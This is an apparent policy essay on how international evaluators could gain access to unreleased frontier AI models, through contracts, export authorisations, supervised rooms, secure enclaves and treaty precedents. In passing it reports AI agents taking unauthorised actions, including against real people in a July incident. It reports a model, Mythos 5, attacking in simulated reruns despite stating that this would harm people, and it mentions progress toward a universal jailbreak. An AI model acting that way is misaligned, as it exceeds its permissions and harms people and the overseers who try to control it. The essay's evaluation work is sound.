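Access is clearly voluntary in Britain. It is also formally voluntary in the United States, although the June order gave developers a reason to hesitate before refusing. The argument is weaker in the EU, where the Commission can demand access to models on the market.

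Developers have less control over recipients than the argument assumes. In June 2026 two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners before any wider release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). By July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026). Both companies kept working with the government. So they will cooperate without full control, at least with a government that can block their sales, which a foreign institute cannot do.

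In 2024, the AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* said that the two institutes would "share model access", which goes further than the published text of their memorandum. Anthropic and OpenAI both signed agreements with the American institute later that year, so the announcement did not deter them. But there is no sign that either institute ever shared its model access with the other, so the companies may never have had anything to object to.

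No developer is publicly known to have withdrawn access because an institute shared something without permission. The closest case is Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI after the institute reported on the July accident. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) notes that Anthropic neither explained the decision nor linked it to those findings. White House pressure is a better explanation. UK AISI had also caught OpenAI's agents taking unauthorised actions in its lab, and OpenAI still let the institute test GPT-6 Astra.

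The lack of cases is weak evidence, though, because institutes have presumably asked before sharing. Nobody knows what a developer would do if an institute shared without asking. The argument is a good reason to ask the developer first, but not to keep findings within the country. Institutes may also need to ask separately about each recipient, since developers are reluctant to be open with a regulator such as the EU AI Office, according to RUSI.

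### Sequence

An unnamed senior US official gave the core of this argument as the security reason for the September request, Stan reports. Spelled out, it is:

1. A model that is very good at finding software flaws helps whoever has it first.
2. The home state can use a head start to find and repair flaws in its own systems.
3. If foreign testers learn what the model can do in the meantime, attacks on those systems become more likely.
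4. Foreign testers should therefore wait.

Both sides accept that a head start is valuable. Security leaders who opposed the June order complained that limits on access put defenders at a disadvantage, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*.

It is harder to show that an allied tester makes an attack more likely. UK AISI is not going to attack the United States, so the danger would have to come from a leak, which makes the sequence argument depend on the security argument. British and American organisations run much of the same software, so a flaw that UK AISI finds could lead to a repair that protects both countries, provided the testers report it quickly and keep it secret until it is repaired.

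Knowing what a model can do is also different from knowing which systems are vulnerable. According to The Next Web, UK AISI reported publicly in April that the Mythos preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Attackers could learn from this that the model was powerful, but not where any real system was weak.

Louise Marie Hurel, writing for RUSI, asks whether the 30-day wait in the June executive order is the minimum needed for a cyber review "or simply the period that proved negotiable". The rival proposals of 14 and 90 days suggest that bargaining played a part. US agencies have not said publicly how long they take to repair the flaws a new model finds.

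It is more reasonable to restrict onward sharing for the time agencies need to fix the serious flaws they have found using the model than to restrict it until US systems are secure. No country ever finishes securing its systems, so the second restriction would never end. The case for restricting sharing also weakens once the public can use some of the same abilities, as happened with Fable 5.1.

The White House's conduct does not suggest a fixed repair period either. The Straits Times described the October reversal as a softer stance on international safety work, not as the end of a round of repairs. On the public evidence, the argument could justify a wait of perhaps a few weeks before release for models with strong cyber abilities. It does not explain why a foreign institute should wait to test a model's help with biology, or why it should be denied access after American companies have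 received it.

### Foreign populations bear the risk

The opposing case also consists of three arguments. The most political of them starts from who gets hurt:

1. A model's misuse or failure can harm people outside the developer's home country.
2. Their governments need to know what the model can do in order to protect them.
3. The home state's tests do not fully meet that need.
4. Those governments, or an evaluator acting for them, should therefore get access or detailed results.

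A Cabinet Office spokesperson made the first point when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, telling ITPro that the risks "do not stop at national borders" and are too much for any one country to handle. The July accident is a small example, since a model can reach real people over the internet wherever they live. Whittaker addresses governments' need to know in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, noting that UK AISI lists better equipping governments as one of two purposes of its work with developers.

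There is reason to think that US tests serve foreigners badly, though no official has publicly argued this. American agencies have most reason to look for threats to American systems. In its multilingual tests, the international network found that safeguards are usually slightly weaker in languages other than English, which a tester working only in English would miss.

Some evidence that people cite for this argument concerns access to use models rather than to test them. University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) presents a white paper arguing that Britain's ability to protect its networks is under threat now that Washington has shown it can withdraw American models. Ordinary customer access would address much of that concern, without any testing by a British institute.

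The argument that foreigners bear the risk supports sharing findings widely more than it supports sharing access widely. People who live downstream of a dam have a claim to flood warnings, and perhaps to the inspection reports, but not necessarily to enter the control room. Nearly every country is exposed to frontier models, so if exposure alone justified access, there would be well over a hundred recipients, and the security argument against sharing access would be much stronger.

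### A second tester finds more

1. Every tester misses some dangerous abilities and some weaknesses in the safeguards.
2. A tester with different staff and methods will find some of what the first one missed.
3. The developer can act on these findings before they matter.
4. A second tester therefore makes the release safer.

If one tester finds half of a model's serious weaknesses and another independently finds half, together they find about three quarters. A third tester would bring the total to about seven eighths. Each added tester contributes less, and the gain also depends on how different the testers are. If they all use the same methods, the extra testers find almost nothing new.

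The case of Fable 5 supports the argument against restrictions. Anthropic had tested it with the US government and reportedly had approval to release it, yet UK AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak within days. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called UK AISI's exclusion from Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said the institute has more overall capacity than CAISI, according to The Next Web.

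UK AISI's follow-up to the July accident also found that, in simulated reruns, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other developers. Such findings can change a developer's risk assessment. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

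The obvious objection is that duplicate testing requires a developer to set up accounts, supply special versions of its model and answer questions in the busiest weeks before a launch, and that taxpayers in two countries may pay for the same test. Some duplication is worthwhile. Singapore's institute found the error in its maths score only because others had run the same test. But repeating a whole set of tests in ten countries would be wasteful.

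A stronger objection is that the second tester does not have to be foreign. METR tested Mythos 5.1, and the United States has other private evaluators that can supply different methods without raising questions about nationality. They may not match a government institute's staff or its access to classified threat information, but nobody has publicly compared the two. The argument therefore supports using an independent, capable tester, but supports using a foreign one only where the best tester is abroad.

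### Findings that outsiders cannot check earn less trust

1. Foreign governments and customers use test results to decide whether to buy a model or restrict it.
2. They have less reason to believe a result they cannot check, especially when the testing government has a stake in the model's success.
3. Restrictions on sharing prevent them from checking.
4. The home state's tests therefore carry less weight abroad than they could.

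The US government has a stake too. In Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, White House spokesman Kush Desai says the president is committed to America's "technological dominance" and that the administration is weighing security concerns that affect allies. Some Americans share foreigners' distrust. Ruberry reports that prominent American organisations from both left and right wrote to demand that the administration release its unpublished AI security framework.

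However, most foreign complaints in 2026 were about losing access to models, not about the credibility of tests. After the June order, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney warned against "overreliance on certain models". The University of Oxford reports that a House of Commons committee warned that Britain might be unable to rely "even on its allies" for technology. These statements show that allies doubt Washington's reliability as a supplier, but are only indirect evidence that they doubt its test results.

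Distrust may also do the United States little harm for now. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that Chinese models would be an attractive back-up for some applications. Leicht added that no country was close enough in data centres or chips to make the Trump administration reconsider. An American official who accepts all four steps could still decide that the restrictions are worth the lost trust.

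### Commercial and intelligence motives

Supporters of restriction can also question why a foreign government wants access. An institute might help its own country's AI companies by passing on what it learns about a developer's methods. This suspicion is plausible, since RUSI reports that BAE Systems, Babcock, Thales UK and others plan to design a "fully sovereign frontier AI model" for Britain, and the EU is promoting home-grown AI tools. A government could also use a powerful model to find flaws in other countries' software and keep them secret for its spies to use.

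No public evidence shows that UK AISI or the EU AI Office has done either. Foreigners who depend on American software have as much reason to be suspicious of what US agencies do with an early model. The National Security Agency, which collects foreign intelligence, decides which models the US framework covers, and CAISI's agreements serve partly to track international competition. Such suspicion is a reason to keep training methods and newly found flaws from anyone who does not need them, but a poor reason to withhold a finding that a safeguard fails, because that finding has little commercial value once the developer has fixed the safeguard.

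### Questions of fact

Four disagreements between the two sides are about facts, and better records could narrow them.

Supporters and opponents of restrictions disagree about how much risk one more recipient adds. Comparing leaks at evaluators with leaks at commercial partners would help, but Hurel and colleagues point out that no comprehensive system exists for publicly reporting such incidents. The two sides also disagree about whether developers would cut off an institute that shared findings. Developers could say in advance which findings they would let an institute pass on, and to whom.

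The length of a justified head start depends on how long repairs take. US agencies could publish repair times afterwards without naming the flaws. To measure the value of a second tester, CAISI and UK AISI could list the weaknesses each found in the same model and count how many only one of them had found. If the lists were nearly identical, the case for separate access would be much weaker.

### Who is entitled to decide

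Evidence about risk could not settle other disagreements. The official's other reason for the September request, "because they're American companies", is about ownership rather than risk. The lawyer Preston Byrne similarly suggested that Britain might get American software earlier if it were not "the global leader in censorship", a complaint about British rules on online speech.

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. The Next Web adds that a British-led network of institutes could then look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. McBride calls any British strategy that relies on UK AISI for more than the next two years "unserious". One can accept his forecast about who will hold power without thinking that the United States ought to have the final say.

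On the other side, Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, says an institute that relies on volunteered models "has no teeth" and wants governments to make independent testing mandatory. EU lawmakers have already claimed a right to test models sold in Europe because they control that market. Developers can also make a claim, because they own the models. In *Britain can't ban its way to AI power*, Dacombe (2026) describes the result for UK AISI as "a system of patronage" that depends on the goodwill of American companies and, officials suspect, of the American government.

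Hurel accepts that governments may have legitimate reasons to see a model early, but objects to how they decide who else may see it. The EU's powers are in a published statute, while the US framework uses a classified threshold. Hurel asks who sets the levels of access, by what published criteria, and what someone "placed on the wrong side of the line" can do about it. Published criteria would let an excluded institute see whether it had failed a security standard, which it could try to meet, or had been excluded only because of its country. They would not settle whether Washington, Brussels or the developer should make the final decision.

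## Arrangements that would let an international evaluator in

No single arrangement removes every obstacle that an international evaluator would have faced in 2026. A contract can secure the developer's consent in advance but cannot bind the Commerce Department, and an export authorisation does not help an evaluator if the developer refuses access. Companies and institutes have tried only a few of the possible arrangements, mostly on a small scale.

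### Naming recipients in the testing agreement

The easiest change is to get the developer's consent to onward sharing before testing starts, when neither side knows the results. If someone asks for a report after the tests, the developer already knows whether the findings are embarrassing and may interpret the consent rule as strictly as it can.

The developer and the institute would agree on who may receive material, what they may receive, and when. No institute has published a clause of this kind, but one might read:

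> CAISI may give the material in Schedule A to the recipients in Schedule B from the dates shown there, once each recipient has signed the confidentiality terms in Schedule C. The Developer has five business days to mark passages that reveal its Proprietary Information, and CAISI will remove them. The Developer may not object on any other ground.

Schedule A might release scores, margins of error and methods on the day the model goes on sale, and transcripts 30 days after the developer has fixed the weaknesses they reveal. Schedule B could name one evaluator or describe a class, such as network members that have passed a security review. Describing a class would avoid renegotiation whenever a new institute joins, though developers would probably prefer to name evaluators. Schedule C would give the developer a contract with the foreign recipient, to partly replace the American criminal penalties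 that do not apply to people abroad.

Under this clause, the developer consents to sharing the report, but the evaluator gets no access to the model. Export rules would still cover some technical passages, and the government could still tell CAISI to withhold the report. The developer could also leave the agreement, so the drafters should state that the clause would still apply to tests already finished.

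### A contract between the developer and the evaluator

An evaluator that wants to run its own tests can ask the developer directly for access, as UK AISI has done with several companies. In CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, attributes its success to early political will, freedom to operate, funding and talent. A body that answers to many governments would probably find freedom to operate the hardest of these to get.

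The evaluator would first pass a security review. The contract would then specify the access, the supporting information and the time allowed. It could use the three standard access levels that Charnock and colleagues propose. AL1 allows only queries, AL2 adds grey-box access and AL3 adds white-box access, and each level comes with more information about the model than the one before. They suggest AL1 for minor updates and AL3 for models whose abilities have increased sharply, or where the decision to release depends on the results. They also warn that a model can change a lot during a 20-day evaluation, so the contract should oblige the developer to supply later versions. A dedicated liaison at the developer would reduce the burden on its other staff.

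Unlike private evaluators, international organisations usually have immunity from national courts, so a developer might be unable to sue one over a leak. The organisation could waive its immunity for such claims or agree to binding arbitration.

A direct contract frees the evaluator from the institute's confidentiality terms, but a government can still pressure the developer. UK AISI had its own relationship with Anthropic but did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before release.

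### A standing export authorisation

A developer probably does not need a licence today to send unpublished weights to an allied institute, but an is-informed letter can impose a licence requirement within hours. A standing authorisation, granted in advance, would let approved evaluators keep working when other foreigners lose access.

US export law already has a similar arrangement for weapons inspectors. Licence exception GOV, set out in eCFR's *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, covers goods and software for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA may take these items on to any country for its official inspections if it keeps control of them and returns them to one of its listed offices when it no longer needs them.

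The exception is broader for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It covers controlled technology that foreign inspectors learn about by looking at American equipment or talking to people at a site, so these disclosures do not need deemed-export licences. The inspectorate must strictly protect business information. The exception does not let inspectors take home samples collected in the United States.

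AI evaluators have no such paragraph, though two other parts of the exception come close. One covers most items for official use by agencies of "cooperating governments", which include Britain and Singapore. An intergovernmental body qualifies only if all its members are cooperating governments, and the eCFR lists the United Nations and the World Bank as examples that do not qualify. A body with the same members as the international network would not qualify either, because Kenya is a member and is not a cooperating government. This part also excludes certain cybersecurity items, which could affect some test transcripts.

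The other covers cooperative programmes between the US government and a foreign government or international organisation. The programme must have a legal basis and an agreement in force. The exporter needs a contract with a US agency and written authorisation from the head of the responsible agency, or a delegate, that lists the items, the end users and any limits on releasing technology. Items controlled because of their use in chemical or biological weapons are excluded. If CAISI ran such a programme with an international evaluator, the commerce secretary, who signed the June order, could also sign the authorisation.

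A better option would be a paragraph written for this purpose that names the evaluator, covers weights, logins and briefings, and applies to all cleared staff regardless of nationality. It should also state that it continues to apply after an is-informed letter, which could otherwise override it. BIS could still suspend or revoke the exception without notice, as it can any other. The developer would also remain free to refuse access, and the White House could ask it to do so.

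### Testing under supervision

In supervised testing, evaluators work in a room at the developer's office, on machines with no outside connection. They leave their phones and laptops outside, run their tests with an escort present, and submit their notes for screening before they go. Charnock and colleagues list document rooms, escorts and staff screening among measures that other industries use routinely. They see on-site work as one way to let evaluators examine a model's internals while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

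Testing a model at the developer's site removes the danger of a second copy and the need to export one. However, the deemed-export rule can still apply to foreign visitors, and the developer may see the test questions. Visitors who can stay for only a week will also find it hard to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

The evaluator's staff could instead work at a national institute. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered to open up UK AISI's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). In making the offer, he did not say whether visitors could work on unreleased models. The developer would have to agree to visitors using UK AISI's access, perhaps through a term that treats them as contractors, as NIST's chatbot-testing agreement does. Those visitors would also lose access to the model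 whenever UK AISI did.

The host can also stop tests, which would delay a visiting team as well as its own staff. UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its agents took unauthorised action against real people in July. It resumed most evaluation activity around the start of October, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had restricted internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designed its tests.

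### Testing in a sealed environment

When an evaluator tests a model through an ordinary login, the developer can see the test questions. Giving the evaluator a copy of the model would expose the weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside testing has to protect both sides, and that existing methods were especially poor at protecting evaluators.

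A secure enclave may make it possible to let an international evaluator in. It is a computing environment whose chips encrypt everything in memory with keys that the machine's operator cannot read. The chips also produce an attestation, which is a signed fingerprint of the software they are running. Each side can check the fingerprint against the software it expected before sending in anything secret.

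UK AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried out the idea in 2024. They used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's, and five rows of a biology dataset in place of UK AISI's secret questions, according to *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues. With everyone on one call, preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes, of which moving the files, running the code and returning the results took only 71 seconds. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the pilot produced useful feedback but protected no real secrets.

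A trial with real secrets followed in 2026, and Google DeepMind announced it that August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model that had been on sale for about a year. AVERI, an American research institute, tested it with unused questions on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, taken from a safety benchmark owned by the consortium MLCommons. Singapore's institute then tested it with private prompts meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

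Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, set out the procedure:

1. One party launches the enclave on a cloud service and pays for it. Its only special power is to switch the enclave off.
2. Both parties check the attestation.
3. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator uploads its questions and test code. Either may hide parts of its code if an automatic check shows that the hidden parts use only approved functions, which cannot send data out.
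4. Each party reviews the other's code and approves the run.
5. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whichever party they agreed on, and shuts down.

According to OpenMined, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers. In AVERI's test, its staff decrypted and judged the answers. Trask and colleagues report no scores, so the trial shows that two organisations can complete the procedure but not whether it gives the same results as an ordinary test.

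The protection was also weaker than the full design. Google's model used some proprietary code that the team did not have time to replace with open-source parts. The evaluators could not inspect all of this code, and the automatic check did not cover it. AVERI knew and accepted this. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly to confirm its fingerprint, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

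The design assumes that the cloud provider and the chip maker will not collude against the user. Here the cloud provider also owned the model, so the evaluators partly relied on the company they were hiding their questions from. A neutral cloud would be better, and the 2024 pilot used Microsoft's.

The trial was also limited to a single Nvidia H100 chip, while the largest models need many chips working together. The team has not yet extended the method to clusters, and the 2024 account warned that the timing of traffic between chips could leak information about a model. The trial tested only prompts and answers. An agent that needs tools, a simulated company network or the internet would be much harder to isolate. Speed is less of a problem, since encryption reduces computing performance by less than 5%. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took more effort.

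Sealed testing has some drawbacks that better engineering would not remove. A developer that cannot see the questions cannot notice an evaluator using a model without safeguards to plan an attack. The parties could let only scores leave the enclave, but then the evaluator could not check the transcripts for errors in its test. The evaluator also needs some assurance that the weights in the enclave belong to the model the developer will sell. The enclave could record a fingerprint of the weights for later comparison, if the developer agreed to show that its commercial servers run the same weights.

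If the enclave is in the United States, the developer does not export the weights. The answers still go abroad, so this does not settle the dispute over whether remote access is an export. The developer must also agree to take part.

### What nuclear and chemical inspectors may see

A treaty could oblige states to admit an evaluator. Each state would first pass a law requiring developers on its territory to cooperate. The evaluator would nominate inspectors, the state would accept or reject them, and those accepted would test models under agreed rules. Testing would no longer depend on the developer's consent, and a government that blocked a test would break a promise to other governments.

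The IAEA's model agreement for states without nuclear weapons requires the agency to "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". The agency may not pass what it learns to any state, organisation or person, with narrow exceptions for its governing board and for staff who need the information for their work. Member governments therefore mostly receive its conclusions. An AI evaluator that copied this rule would reassure developers worried about rivals and regulators, but other governments would have to take its findings largely on trust.

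States also have a say over individual inspectors. The agency proposes a person, giving their nationality and qualifications, and the state has 30 days to accept. Under a later protocol, the state accepts by default if it does not respond within three months. The agency's board can take up repeated refusals, but a state can still damage inspections, as Iran did in 2023 when it barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors. An AI evaluator could at least have its staff approved long before a model was ready, to avoid disputes over their nationality in launch week.

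Especially sensitive design information can stay on the state's premises, where inspectors examine it. This resembles supervised testing. An American rule reproduced by FindLaw lets nuclear companies give IAEA inspectors copies of classified documents if officials have specifically authorised the disclosure. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the authorisation does not cover Restricted Data, which includes the design of nuclear weapons.

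Companies can ask the NRC to protect particular documents if they give full reasons. The NRC then tries to balance their competitive position against the US promise to cooperate with the IAEA. Switzerland's *Safeguards Ordinance* (2021) requires the federal energy office to consult whoever controls the site before deciding whether inspectors may see sensitive information. In both countries the government makes the final decision. A similar arrangement for AI would move the decision from the developer to the government, which in 2026 was usually the bigger obstacle.

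The Chemical Weapons Convention has more detailed rules in its *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, which covers general principles, staff conduct, on-site inspections and breaches. The OPCW must "require only the minimum amount of information and data necessary" for its work. If it suspects a leak, its director-general investigates and can waive a staff member's immunity in a serious case. The organisation is not liable for leaks by its staff, and developers would probably refuse that term.

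The convention uses "managed access" for inspections that one state demands of another. The inspected state may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to whether listed chemicals are present. A state that gives less than full access must make "every reasonable effort" to resolve the concern another way. Restricted sample analysis is the most useful precedent for AI, because a test in a sealed environment could similarly reveal only whether a model exceeded a danger threshold.

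Managed access works in chemical plants because most of their secrets have nothing to do with chemical weapons. An inspector can check a tank for nerve agent without learning how the plant makes its pesticide. But a frontier model's weights contain both the commercial secret and the dangerous ability, and nobody can show an evaluator one while hiding the other.

Nuclear inspectors can also compare the amount of material a state declares with the amount they measure. No equivalent quantity measures how dangerous a model is. Test results depend on the testers' skill and tools, and the developer can retrain the model the following week. Missing plutonium also leaves a gap in the accounts, whereas a thief can copy a model's weights without removing the original.

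The comparison is weakest for the countries that matter most. The United States, as a nuclear-weapon state, accepts IAEA inspections voluntarily and can exclude sites of direct national security significance. The US law implementing the chemical treaty lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and inspectors need a warrant if a company does not consent. The treaty has been in force since 1997, but no state appears to have used its right to demand a managed-access inspection of another. If an AI treaty had similar exceptions, the United States could have invoked them in both June and September 2026.

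### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies, in 2027 and wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Burnham has proposed four guardrails: that people can control AI and step in when it goes wrong, that the public is confident AI is a force for good and kept out of the hands of bad actors, that developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, and that "independent experts can check developers are managing those risks".

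This is the current diplomatic proposal closest to a duty to admit outside evaluators. However, the Prime Minister's Office does not specify who would appoint the experts, whether they could test a model before release or only read the company's documents, or what would happen if a developer or its government refused. Checking that a company manages risks might not involve any access to a model. UK AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami, which may answer some of these questions.

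For now the proposal relies on cooperation. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them UK AISI's help with independent evaluation. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law. UK AISI will therefore probably enter the negotiations without a legal right to test the models it is offering to help other countries assess.

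G20 declarations are political commitments, so the Compact would not legally bind states unless they later negotiated a treaty. Even a declaration may be hard to agree on. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), relaying a Politico report, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. A testing body that included every G20 state would also not count as a cooperating government under US export rules, because China and Russia would be members.

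A smaller group could start sooner. If Britain and other close US partners set up an intergovernmental body made up only of cooperating governments, American developers could use the existing exception for most items. But it would exclude many of the countries that have no other way to check a frontier model.

### One arrangement for the three requests

The international evaluator in the earlier example asked a national institute for a login to an unreleased model, a copy to run on its own machines, and the full test report. Suppose the institute is CAISI and the developer is in California. A combined arrangement could serve the purpose of all three requests, though not in the form the evaluator wanted.

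Most of the work would come before there was a model to test. The evaluator would sign a contract with the developer and agree to CAISI's confidentiality terms. CAISI and the developer would add the evaluator to their list of recipients. BIS would issue a standing authorisation covering the evaluator's cleared staff, and the evaluator would replace anyone BIS rejected. The developer would promise to start the evaluator's tests at the same time as CAISI's, so that a review by the US first did not use up the weeks before launch.

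The international evaluator would test the model without using CAISI's login. The developer would load a version of the model without safeguards into a secure enclave in the United States, run by a cloud company that belongs to neither the developer nor the evaluator. The evaluator would upload its questions from abroad and receive the model's answers, and both parties would approve the code run in the enclave. For the most hazardous subjects, the evaluator might agree to receive only scores.

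The evaluator would not get a copy of the model's weights. It wanted one partly to keep its test questions private, which the enclave does, and partly to retrain the model and study its internals. A few of its staff would do the retraining and internal study in a supervised room at the developer's office. They would need visas as well as the export authorisation, and would take home only screened notes.

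The developer would have five days to mark its proprietary passages in the report. CAISI would remove them, along with any classified or export-controlled material that the evaluator is not allowed to receive, and send the rest on the agreed date. Other agencies that supplied classified material would decide whether any of it could be released.

| Request | What the evaluator gets | Who must consent | Who could still stop it |
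| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Login | A sealed remote session | The developer, BIS if a licence is required, and the cloud company | Any of them, or the White House by asking the developer |
| Copy of the weights | Supervised work on site | The developer, BIS if controlled technology is involved, and the visa authorities | Any of them, or the White House by asking the developer |
| Full report | An edited report | The developer, in advance, and any agency whose classified material it contains | CAISI or its superiors in government |

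The evaluator would depend much less on CAISI, whose consent it would need only for the report. It would still depend on the developer, which could refuse to approve a run even after signing the contract. The evaluator could claim damages, but damages awarded after launch would not make up for the missed test. The evaluator would also depend on the US government, which could suspend the export authorisation or privately ask the developer to wait.

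A treaty would make some of these refusals breaches of international law, but another state would have to complain, and the model could be on sale long before anyone ruled on the complaint. A more modest contract term could help sooner by entitling the evaluator to publish the date of any refusal, who made it and the reason given, without revealing anything about the model. Under such a term, the public would have learned on the day Mythos 5.1 came out in September 2026 whether Anthropic had kept it from UK AISI by choice or at the White House's request.
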